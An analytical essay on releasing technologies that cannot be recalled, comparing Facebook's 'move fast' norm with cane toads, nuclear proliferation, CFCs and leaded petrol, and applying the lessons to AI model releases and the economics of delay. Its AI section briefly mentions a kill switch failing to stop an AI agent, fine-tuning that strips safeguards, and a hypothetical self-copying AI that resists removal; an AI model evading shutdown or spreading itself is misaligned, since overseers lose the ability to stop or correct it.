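# Releasing technologies that cannot be taken back: the "move fast and break things" norm and the case for caution with transformative AI

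## The "move fast and break things" norm and what it takes for granted

"Move fast and break things" was a motto of the social media company Facebook (now Meta). The phrase now describes the practice of releasing a technology early, watching what goes wrong, and repairing it afterwards. Software companies have worked this way for about two decades, and it has served them well for many products because they can change or withdraw a faulty version within hours.

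Some technologies cannot be taken back once they are released. Nobody can call back a living organism that has spread in the wild, or delete every copy of a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Irreversibility is a matter of degree in practice. A release is irreversible if nobody can undo it at all, or if undoing it would be so expensive, slow or incomplete that nobody will manage it. Engineers and regulators in nuclear power and biotechnology have spent decades working out how to proceed when a release is irreversible. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) adopted many of the software industry's habits, and people who build, study and regulate AI disagree about whether those habits suit the systems now coming into use.

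### Where the motto came from

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, explained the motto in a public letter in February 2012, when the company applied to sell its shares on the stock market. The letter is part of Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), the document that US law requires for such a sale. It describes the company's "Hacker Way" of building by quick releases and small corrections. Zuckerberg wrote that most companies slow down as they grow because they fear mistakes more than lost opportunities. The idea of the motto, he wrote, is that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough."

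Employees already knew the saying. Fortune's *Inside Facebook* (May 2012) reported that it appeared on posters all over the company's campus, alongside "Done is better than perfect". Zuckerberg argued that a company that moves fast finds out sooner what works, and he accepted that some things would break as a result. Facebook had built a testing system that could try out thousands of versions of the site at once.

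Two years later the company dropped the motto. On 30 April 2014, at Facebook's f8 developer conference, Zuckerberg announced a replacement, "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). In a transcript published by The Singju Post, he gives speed as the reason. Engineers had tolerated a few bugs in order to move quickly, then lost more time fixing them than they had gained. AP reported that Facebook had also lost time backing out of features that users disliked, which Zuckerberg did not mention. He conceded, in remarks quoted by Business Insider, that the company might now "move a little bit slower upfront". *f8 2014* (2014), Facebook's own summary of the day, lists stability for developers as the first theme, and in it the company promises to support core products for two years.

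Zuckerberg did not cite harm to the public as a reason for changing the motto. Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026), an essay on an academic group blog, argues that Facebook reworded the slogan but kept the attitude. That is a fair reading of the speech, in which he described the change as a better strategy for moving fast.

### Why it works for a website

Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale*, a 2017 post by the company's engineers, explains how a change to the site reached its users. By 2016 engineers were adding more than 1,000 changes a day. Each one had to pass automated tests before it went to Facebook's own employees. If alerts went off, an emergency stop button kept the release from going further. Otherwise the change went to 2 percent of the live site, where engineers watched for faults that the employees had missed, and then to everyone. The whole sequence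 took a few hours. Engineers also put many new features behind switches, so they could turn off one that caused trouble without touching the rest of the code.

The total harm from a mistake under this arrangement is roughly the number of people exposed, times the hours the fault lasts, times the harm per person per hour, plus any harm that remains after the engineers switch the fault off. The number exposed can be large, since 2 percent of the 845 million monthly users that Facebook counted at the end of 2011 would be about 17 million people. But the hours are few, and the harm per hour (a dead button, a photo that will not load) is slight. The harm that remains is usually close to zero, because the old version is still on the company's servers and still works. Under these conditions, engineers can break things with little harm, and they learn more, and faster, than they would by trying to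 predict every fault in advance.

Facebook released updates more slowly for software that ran outside its own machines. The company controls every layer of its website, whereas a mobile app runs on the user's phone and depends on tools that make rapid changes harder. Facebook released new app versions once a week, after trying them on early users who included about a million Android testers. The number of critical issues stayed almost constant as the interval between releases shrank from four weeks to one. This evidence comes from Facebook itself and covers only faults that engineers record as issues.

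Other faults do not look like faults to an engineer, because the software works as designed. In the 2014 speech, as The Singju Post transcribed it, Zuckerberg also announced that apps could no longer ask users for data their friends had shared, such as photos. The feature had done what its designers intended, but people had been surprised to learn where their data went. Facebook could stop new requests by changing its own software, but this does not retrieve the copies that app developers already hold, so even a website can cause harm that remains after a feature is turned off.

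### One-way and two-way doors

The motto leaves out the distinction between decisions that can be reversed and decisions that cannot. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, drew it in the company's letter to shareholders for 2015. He wrote that some decisions are "one-way doors", which are consequential and irreversible or nearly so, and that a company should make them slowly and after wide consultation. He called most decisions "two-way doors", which can be reversed and should be made quickly by one person with good judgement or a small group. Amazon's letter for 2024 still used the distinction, and described going back through a one-way door as "quite difficult (if not impossible)".

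Bezos was mainly worried about slowness. He argued that large companies tend to use the heavy procedure for everything, and so become timid and stop inventing. He dealt with the opposite error in a footnote: companies that habitually use the light procedure for one-way doors "go extinct before they get large", which is why we see few of them. That is a sufficient answer for a retailer, because a careless retailer bears most of the loss itself, disappears, and leaves the market to others. The answer fails when the loss falls on outsiders, because a product can go on doing harm after the company that made it goes bankrupt.

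In the same letter, Bezos wrote that a company should always take a bet with a 10 percent chance of paying 100 times the stake, an argument many technology investors would recognise. Ten such bets cost ten stakes and return a hundred on average, even though nine in ten lose. The argument depends on two facts about business: nobody loses more than the stake, and the loser can still place the next bet.

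### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a short book from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, Adam Thierer turned the attitude into a rule for governments. He argued that the law should permit experiments with new technologies and business models by default. Anyone who wanted to restrict an invention would have to make a compelling case that it would bring serious harm to society. Otherwise it should go ahead, and people could deal with any problems later. Thierer contrasted this with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm.

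Thierer's main example is the internet. He writes that US rules barred its commercial use until 1989, and that a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that commercial email on ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal and antisocial. After the government lifted the restrictions, online shops, search engines and social networks appeared without anyone first asking a regulator. The harm from the earlier ban had gone unnoticed because people don't miss services that were never built. Thierer also borrows an argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky: if people may act only once they know the outcome, they can never act, and the dangers a new technology would have reduced continue to hurt people.

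That last point applies well beyond the internet, since delays to medicines cause deaths too. But the ban on commercial use was a mistake that the government could correct, though some years were lost. Thierer's confidence in experiment also depends on mistakes being correctable. He borrows from the writer Virginia Postrel the idea that mistakes are the "correctable by-products" of trying things, which is mostly true for the products he had most in mind, such as wearable devices and smart appliances. He accepts an exception for practices whose possible harm is extreme and physical, which American law has sometimes restricted in advance, but he calls such cases extremely rare. Much of the disagreement between Thierer and more cautious writers is about how rare they are and whether advanced AI is one.

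Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who sits on Meta's board, argues in his 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He has also compared resistance to AI with Britain's "red flag" laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of motor vehicles. Crooked Timber checks the comparison against the history of British roads. Parliament wrote the flag rule for steam traction engines, which people feared would scare horses, and dropped it in 1878, before the first petrol car. In 1931 it scrapped speed limits for cars. By 1934 cars were killing more than 7,000 people a year, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists. Parliament introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas in 1935, the police enforced it, and deaths fell by more than a tenth in the first year. Deaths are now below 2,000 a year.

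Both sides can use this story. Britain learned to live with the car by trial and error, and the errors killed thousands of people. It could learn that way because the deaths were visible and new rules applied to cars already on the road.

In the United States, something close to Thierer's default is now federal policy on AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening lines. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the order disclaims any authority to require a licence, advance clearance or a permit for an AI model. *The high price of regulating AI*, an article from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, gives a newer version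 of Thierer's test: experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat", while targeted laws deal with specific abuses. Under that test, a harm that is slow to appear or hard to specify beforehand is not a reason to stop an experiment.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is about harms that are slow to appear. Collingridge argued that anyone who tries to steer a technology faces a double bind. While the technology is young, people could change it easily, but they do not yet know what it will do, because its effects show only after wide use. By the time they know, industries, habits and investments have grown up around it, and change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

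Facebook's release system avoids the dilemma because engineers learn within a few hours how a change behaves among real users, while the site is still as easy to alter as it was before. The method fails when a technology becomes hard to change before its effects appear. A simple rule favoring either caution or speed helps little, because waiting until the effects are known may mean waiting for knowledge that only use can supply, and leaving problems to be fixed later may mean starting when a fix is no longer possible.

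Collingridge still favored experimenting, through what he called intelligent trial and error. He recommended that people take small steps that match the pace at which they learn, spread the power to decide, keep designs flexible, limit the harm from mistakes, and avoid technologies whose design rules this out. Zuckerberg and Thierer would agree with most of this, but unlike them, Collingridge held that people must build the ability to correct mistakes into a technology, and check that it is there, before they rely on it.

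### What release means for AI

The AI systems behind current chatbots are very large sets of numbers, called model weights, which computers adjust during training until the system performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it. Deployment means putting a technology to real use, including when a developer uses its own AI system internally. Release means making the technology available to people outside the organization that developed it, so a company may deploy a model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

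With hosted access, the developer keeps a model's weights on its own computers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can change the model or switch it off, much as Facebook can with its website. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download but cannot change or switch off the downloaded copies.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Because this definition depends on effects, Collingridge's problem of missing information applies to the term itself, and people may agree that a system is transformative only after those changes have happened. They may also have less time to act than they expect. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, a work on how governments should regulate transformative AI, discusses Thierer's hands-off approach as one possible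 answer and notes that experts forecast exponential growth badly. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency forecast that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25 percent a year.

Some people who have worked at AI companies think the website method has already stopped working. Reuters' *Ten days that changed course of AI* (2026) reports that the AI race had followed the "move fast and break things" principle for years. Joe Benton, who had just resigned as a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, told Reuters that if development continues at its present rate "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them". David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, objects to that company's "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems in succession and learning from each. Tom's Hardware's *Former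 OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his essay in The Atlantic, in which he calls this a reactive approach that guarantees failures and says AI companies should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. He cites a case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. If he is right about that case, hosted access gives less control than its definition suggests.

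His larger claim, that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any single reactor meltdown, depends on how likely such a loss is. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive a "distraction".

Someone deciding on a release does not need to settle that dispute first. The decision breaks down into smaller questions, and their order matters because a clear answer to an early one can make later ones unnecessary.

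1. What would nobody be able to undo? If the answer is nothing of importance, the website method is the right one, and the decision can be quick.
2. What would waiting teach? Delay helps only with risks that time and research can bring to light before wide use.
3. How bad is the worst failure, and would anyone be in a position to recover from it?
4. Who has to prove what? Either the developer must show that the release is safe enough, or the objector must show that it is dangerous, and someone has to say how strong the proof must be.
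5. Can the developer test the technology in containment and then widen its use in steps, with a real chance of stopping at each one?
6. In what form should the release happen, to whom, and when? For an AI model this includes the choice between hosted access and open weights.
7. If the release goes wrong, who can withdraw it, how fast, and what stays behind?
8. What will rivals do in the meantime? A developer who holds back while a competitor releases the same thing may have prevented nothing.

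## Finding out what cannot be undone

Knowing why past technologies were hard to withdraw helps a developer identify what nobody could undo after a release. Technologies that people later regretted have persisted for five main reasons: they reproduced, they were easy to copy, they took a very long time to decay, users had arranged their work and equipment around them, or someone with power gained from keeping them. Several of these reasons can apply to the same release, and a developer can check for each beforehand by asking a simple question.

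### Things that reproduce

One way to judge whether a release can be undone is to ask whether there would be more of the technology next year if everyone involved stopped work today. There would not be more of a factory product, but there might be more of an animal that breeds in the wild.

In June 1935 the entomologist Reginald Mungomery caught 102 cane toads in Hawaii and took them to Queensland, Australia, where beetles were damaging the sugar cane. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* records that all but one survived the journey. They bred in an enclosure near Gordonvale, and within two months there were about 24 times as many. One person could have ended the experiment in an afternoon until 19 August, when the researchers released 2,400 of the toads.

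The toads failed to control the beetles. According to PestSmart, they have spread over more than a million square kilometres, and after crossing into Western Australia in 2009 they kept moving west at about 55 kilometres a year. The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* quotes Walter Froggatt, another entomologist, who warned in 1936 that the toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". His warning came a year too late. A year's delay matters a great deal with a breeding animal, because a population that doubles annually is about a thousand times larger after ten years, and getting rid of it requires catching nearly every one.

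The case of Froggatt's cactus, the prickly pear, ended better. In 1926 Australian scientists released a South American moth whose caterpillars eat the plant, and within about a decade the caterpillars had destroyed most of it. Nobody could recall the moth either. An irreversible release can turn out well, but the people who make it have to be right the first time. Biologists face the same problem with gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population by inheritance.

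### Knowledge and files

One test of whether a release can be undone is whether someone who has the technology can pass on a copy without its makers' help. Knowledge can always be passed on this way, and the atomic bomb is the best-known case of a government trying to keep knowledge to itself. The United States tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, although American intelligence analysts had written that July that the most probable date was mid-1953.

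Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, gave Soviet agents details of the design, and Soviet engineers copied it closely. But the most valuable information, that a bomb would work, was public after Hiroshima. The US government published a general account of the methods within a week of the bombing. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

Nobody could take back the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, but the weapons spread much less than people feared. President Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Building a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and hard to hide. Governments can therefore monitor the material even though the physics is public. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them all, though it still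 had the know-how.

A second question to ask about anything copyable is what else the copier would need. A bomb design is useless without a scarce metal, but a song or a piece of software needs only an ordinary computer, so once copies are in circulation, no one can limit their use by controlling a scarce material.

### Substances that last

One way to judge whether a release can be undone is to ask how much would be left in fifty years if people stopped adding to it now. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators and aerosol sprays from the 1930s onwards. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that these chemicals circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting. When they drift up into the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, each of which destroys ozone repeatedly. The ozone layer shields people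 from radiation that causes skin cancer. CFCs were attractive because they were so unreactive, which made them safe in a kitchen but also meant that nothing removed them from the air on the way up.

Each year roughly the same fraction of such a gas disappears. If a molecule lasts T years on average, the share left t years after the last emission is e^(−t/T). One of the most common CFCs lasts about 100 years on average, so about 61 percent remains after fifty years and 37 percent after a century. The decline is slow, but unlike the toads, the gas becomes scarcer once people stop making it. Lead is worse because it is an element and never breaks down, and some nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

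### Equipment, skills and habits

One way to judge whether a technology can be undone is to ask what people would have to rebuild or relearn to do without it. Thomas P. Hughes, a historian of technology, used the term "technological momentum" for the way this burden grows. He thought that theorists who said society shapes technology were right about young technologies, and that those who said technology shapes society were right about mature ones. Collingridge also described how technologies become harder to change, but Hughes was more interested in the people and equipment that make them so.

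He developed the idea in a 1969 study of the German chemical industry. Engineers at BASF had learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen under very high pressure, and opened their first large plant in 1913. During the First World War the government needed ammonia for explosives and paid for a much bigger plant. When the war ended, the company had a large staff with a rare skill and too little work for them. It began using the same high-pressure methods to make methanol in 1923 and to make petrol from coal in 1927.

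The petrol cost far more than imported petrol. In December 1933 IG Farben, which BASF had by then merged into, signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed it a price and a market. Hughes argued that the firm's investment in the technology helped push it into that contract. He did not think the outcome was inevitable, and one case can't show how much was due to momentum rather than greed or politics. But the company had the skills before it looked for uses and customers, which fits his argument.

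### People who gain from keeping it

Whether a technology can be withdrawn depends partly on who would lose if it went away and whether they could prevent that. Users often have good reasons to resist, as when a patient depends on a drug. Sellers often resist too. Innospec was one of the last makers of tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol. In March 2010 its British subsidiary pleaded guilty in a London court to conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials to keep selling the additive there, and the court fined it $12.7 million. By then the science on lead had been clear for decades. States can be just as stubborn, and no country with a large nuclear arsenal has been willing to give it up first.

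People can change this obstacle by agreement, payment or law, unlike the others. It is also easy to overlook before a release, because the group that will defend a technology forms only once somebody starts to profit from it.

### Measuring how hard something is to undo

The answers to these questions are rarely a clean yes or no, so it makes more sense to estimate what undoing would cost, how long it would take, and how much would still be left at the end. The sum for a faulty website change works here too, with the time split in two. Suppose a technology does harm at a steady rate h per year. People need N years to recognise the harm and agree to act, then U years to undo the release, and some damage P is beyond repair. The total is about

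h × (N + U) + P.

For a faulty change to Facebook's site, N and U are usually measured in hours and P is usually close to zero. For CFCs, N was about fifty years, and U will be eighty or more. Harm tends to grow with use rather than arrive at a steady rate, so the formula understates the harm from a long N.

The two best-known successful reversals, CFCs and leaded petrol, went wrong at different points in this sum.

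### CFCs: a late warning and a quick agreement

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer was thinning dramatically over Antarctica every spring. On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase the chemicals out. Every country has since ratified it, which is rare, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

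Several circumstances made this possible. A fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could also sell the replacements. Satellite maps of the ozone hole made the harm easy to see. Poorer countries got extra time and financial help to comply, and the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join, so they had little to gain by staying out. Negotiators could deal with momentum and vested interests in these ways, but all they could do about persistence was stop adding CFCs to the atmosphere and wait.

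The ozone layer is taking decades to recover. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) quotes a US government scientist, Stephen Montzka, who says the amount of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the hole appeared. The last full international assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. NASA's November 2026 estimate for the Antarctic is the 2070s. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* for 2026, due in full at the end of the year, may change the dates again.

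Weather makes the trend hard to see in any single year. The 2025 ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because the ring of winds around the pole was unusually strong. Even so, Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated in a release from NOAA (2026), the US weather and oceans agency, that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

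Part of the delay comes from a gap in the treaty. Its limits do not cover feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that this was wrong. According to Down To Earth's report on the study, *Repair delayed* (2026), about 3.6 percent escapes, and feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, when experts had expected it to fall. At current rates this would delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven), to about 2073. That implies an original date of around 2066, far later than the 2040 in the 2022 assessment, so the study and the assessment evidently measure recovery differently. The length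 of the delay is probably safer to rely on than the date.

Old insulation and landfills still leak CFCs despite the treaty, and nobody can undo the skin cancers and cataracts that the extra ultraviolet light has already caused. The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced the older chemicals also created a new problem, because they are strong greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to cut those as well in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) credits with avoiding 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Members are still paying 39 years after the original treaty. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries comply, of which $360 million is new money.

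### Leaded petrol: an early warning and a slow end

Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead made engines run better, according to Michigan Public (2021), and leaded petrol went into use the next year. NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021) dates the first health concerns to 1924, when several workers making the additive died of lead poisoning. Yet almost all petrol sold worldwide contained lead until the 1970s, according to Africanews (2021).

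Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021, after a 19-year campaign described in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). When the campaign began in 2002, the United States, China and India had already given up the fuel, but about 117 countries had not, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021). In the sum above, N was short if we go by when the first doctors objected, and very long if we go by when governments accepted that they were right.

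Luck helped end the use of leaded petrol. From 1975 American carmakers fitted catalytic converters to reduce other kinds of pollution, and lead ruins them. Every new car then needed unleaded petrol, so drivers' dependence on their cars became a reason to remove lead. Refineries also had other ways to get the same engine performance. A country that banned lead got cleaner air for its own children whatever its neighbours did, so it did not need a treaty first. But countries without the money or the political will could put off a ban for decades.

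The withdrawal stopped new lead from leaving exhaust pipes but did little about the lead already released. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) notes that experts linked the fuel to polluted soil, where much of the lead remains. Sharon Atieno, a science journalist, cites studies suggesting that exposure lowered children's IQ by 5 to 10 points, and those children are now adults. UNEP estimates that the end of leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. That figure comes from a model and may be far off, but even if the true number were a quarter of it, each decade of delay would have led to about three million premature deaths. The "official end" applies only to road vehicles, and small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel in many places.

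### Is everything irreversible?

One might object that the idea of irreversibility is too vague to guide a decision. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2010) points out that time runs in one direction, so any loss is in a sense irreversible. If the word covers a spilled drink as well as an extinct species, people can use it to block anything they dislike. Caution can also cause irreversible losses. A death that occurs because regulators are still considering a medicine is as permanent as one caused by a bad medicine.

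The philosopher Neil Manson, in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and considers whether each only describes the facts or also contains a value judgement. Nearly everything that happens is irreversible in the thermodynamic sense, including the shattering of a cup, so this sense doesn't help us decide what to do. Doctors call an injury irreversible when no treatment will restore the patient, which can change as medicine improves. In the economic sense, undoing something is possible but costs too much.

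Cost, time and completeness mostly measure irreversibility in the economic sense. They involve a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how much restoring a thing is worth, but I think this is less of a weakness than it sounds.

A broken cup and an extinct species can both be called irreversible losses, but the cup can be replaced for a few pounds and the species cannot be bought back at any price. Anyone who uses the word for both can be asked what each would cost to replace. Sunstein offers two more precise meanings. An irreversible loss can be one that removes the option to change course while the future is uncertain, or one that is different in kind because the thing lost was unique. Farmland overrun by toads is mainly the first sort of loss, since Queensland gave up the option of reversing its decision, while a child's lost abilities are the second.

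The point about medicines is harder to answer, and deaths from delay should count in full. But a regulator can end a mistaken delay, and the deaths it causes then stop. The US government, for example, ended its ban on commercial use of the internet. Queensland's sugar researchers could not have stopped the toads from spreading by admitting that releasing them was a mistake. Some delays continue after the decision to end them, for instance when skilled people have left an industry that stopped building, so the same five questions are worth asking about a ban.

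### The five questions applied to an AI release

Whether an AI release can be undone depends on which part of it is in question. Published model weights are the clearest case of a part that cannot be taken back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, says that open-weight models have "no undo button". Users can also remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Licence terms offer little protection. The report mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been put to Chinese military use although the licence forbade it.

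The copies also spread fast. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Permanence has a benefit, since no company can cut off a researcher who has a copy. Özcan and colleagues want some advanced models to be open once their developers have shown that they are safe. Safety has to be shown before release because an open model, like the prickly pear moth, cannot be recalled.

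Switching off a hosted model does not reverse what it has already done, and if someone has leaked the weights, it does not stop other people from running copies. An AI agent's actions also vary in how hard they are to undo. A bank may return a payment the agent made and a backup may restore a file it deleted, but someone who has read an email it sent will still know what the email said.

Like the physics of the atomic bomb, published knowledge about how to train AI models cannot be taken back, but using it to train the most capable models also takes a great many specialised chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer. Users' reliance on AI is an example of Hughes's technological momentum, and how strong that momentum already is remains an empirical question.

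A system that copied itself from computer to computer would be hard to remove for the same reasons as both the toad and the file. The Conficker worm, an ordinary piece of software that spread this way, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it used. A decade later it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines. An AI system would need much more computing power than a worm, which limits where copies could run, but it might be able to respond to attempts to remove it.

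| Part of the release | Does it reproduce? | Can others copy it? | Does it last? | What would people have to rebuild? | Who would resist withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No | Yes, without limit | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Products that run on the copies | Anyone with a copy, who can simply keep it |
| Hosted model | No | Only if the weights leak | Until the developer switches it off | Products and routines that depend on access | The developer and its paying customers |
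| Acts already done by AI agents | No | Data and messages, yes; payments, no | Depends on the act and on backups | Whatever others have since built on the result | Whoever received the money or data |
| Published know-how | No | Yes, though using it may take scarce chips | Indefinitely | Later research that builds on it | Rivals who use it |
| Users' reliance | No, though habits spread among colleagues | No | Until people relearn the skill or replace the tool | Skills, staffing and working methods | Users and their employers |
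| Systems that copy themselves | Yes | Yes, with or without human help | As long as one machine runs a copy | Machines and networks that need cleaning | Anyone who profits from running them |

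## Working out what waiting would teach

A developer who finds that nobody could undo a release can still delay it to find out whether the technology is dangerous. Economists worked out the value of such a delay in the 1970s for decisions about wild land, and several have recently applied the same reasoning to AI. They agree that delay is worth nothing unless someone learns from it, but disagree about how people learn that a technology is harmful. Some assume that time and research will reveal the danger without wide use (learning by waiting), while others think it shows only once the technology is in real use (learning by use).

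### What a delay is worth

Suppose a technology would earn 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. If it is, it will cause harm of 80 in the second period, and nobody can stop the harm once the technology is out. Research will show by the end of the first period whether it is dangerous.

Releasing the technology now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 80 = 4 on average, so a developer who only compared expected benefits with expected harms would go ahead. Waiting brings no benefit in the first period, but it lets the developer find out whether the technology is safe and release it only if it is. That is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, twice as much as releasing now. This result doesn't assume a dislike of risk, because both figures are plain averages.

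A developer who could stop the technology after release would do better still. It would release at once, earn 10, and continue into the second period only if the research found no danger, which gives 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18. So finding a way to make a release stoppable, if one exists, is worth more than waiting.

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and also Claude Henry, described the gain from being able to use what one learns before making an irreversible choice. Economists call this gain quasi-option value and measure it in two ways. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, starts with the value of waiting and learning (8) and subtracts the better of the two immediate commitments, which here are releasing now (4) and never releasing (0). That gives 8 − 4 = 4. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, instead subtract the value of waiting without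 learning anything. This is 0, because a developer who had learned nothing would expect to lose 6 by releasing in the second period, and so would not release. Their measure gives 8 − 0 = 8. The decision is the same either way. The OECD warns against adding quasi-option value to a project's benefits, since a proper comparison of releasing now with waiting already includes it.

The example assumes that research always finds the danger. If it finds only a share s of dangerous technologies, the developer will release the rest by mistake, and waiting is worth 8 − 14 × (1 − s). This is more than 4 only if s is above about 71 percent. If research finds nothing, waiting is worth 0 and releasing now is better.

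The example also assumes that ending the delay costs the developer nothing. Suppose the team breaks up during the wait and reassembling it costs 5. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 4, which is no better than releasing now. The OECD gives climate change as a case where both choices are partly irreversible. Governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions, but if they wait to learn more, the climate warms in the meantime, and that warming is hard to reverse.

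Fisher and Hanemann estimated the value of waiting in a partly hypothetical case about a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They assumed a 25 percent chance that breeders would get anything valuable from it. They put the land's expected future benefits at $3.11 billion with development and $0.76 billion with preservation. Preserving the land for now, while researchers studied the plant, had an option value of $0.33 billion. Development should therefore go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

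There are few real estimates of what waiting to learn is worth. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified keeping more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 percent of what people would pay for the clean-up, though the survey had only 158 respondents.

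Business economists studying investment reached the same idea, which they call a real option. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 and makes one item a year. The item sells for 100 today, and from next year it will sell permanently for either 150 or 50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth 100 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth about 295 on average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that this is formally equivalent to quasi-option value, and noted that the option to postpone is valuable only because the investor learns by waiting.

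### When time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman, applies this reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy. In its model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. They give the example of schools, where teachers may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that students learn less with them. The damage grows with the quality of the technology, because a more capable tool can do more harm.

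Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance at 20 percent, and assume that a disaster, if there is to be one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. This means that it has about a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year. Each quiet year is weak evidence that there will be no disaster. It is weak because a quiet year is still about 95 percent likely when a disaster is on its way. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the 5 percent, Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence) makes μ fall at the rate

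λ × μ × (1 − μ).

Starting from 20 percent, μ is about 13 percent after ten quiet years, 8 percent after twenty and 3 percent after forty.

A sector should switch once the gain from using the new technology this year is larger than the expected loss from being stuck with it. For a sector equally suited to both technologies, the rule is to switch when

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O / (r − g) + (D − 1) × N / (r − h)].

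N and O are what the sector would produce this year with the new and the old technology. The chance that a sector cannot switch back is η, set at one half. The discount rate r, at which future amounts lose value, is 4 percent a year, and g and h are the growth rates of the old and the new technology. D is the damage after a disaster, as a multiple of what the sector produces with the new technology. The bracket is a stuck sector's total loss, which is the old output it can never go back to plus the yearly excess of damage over output.

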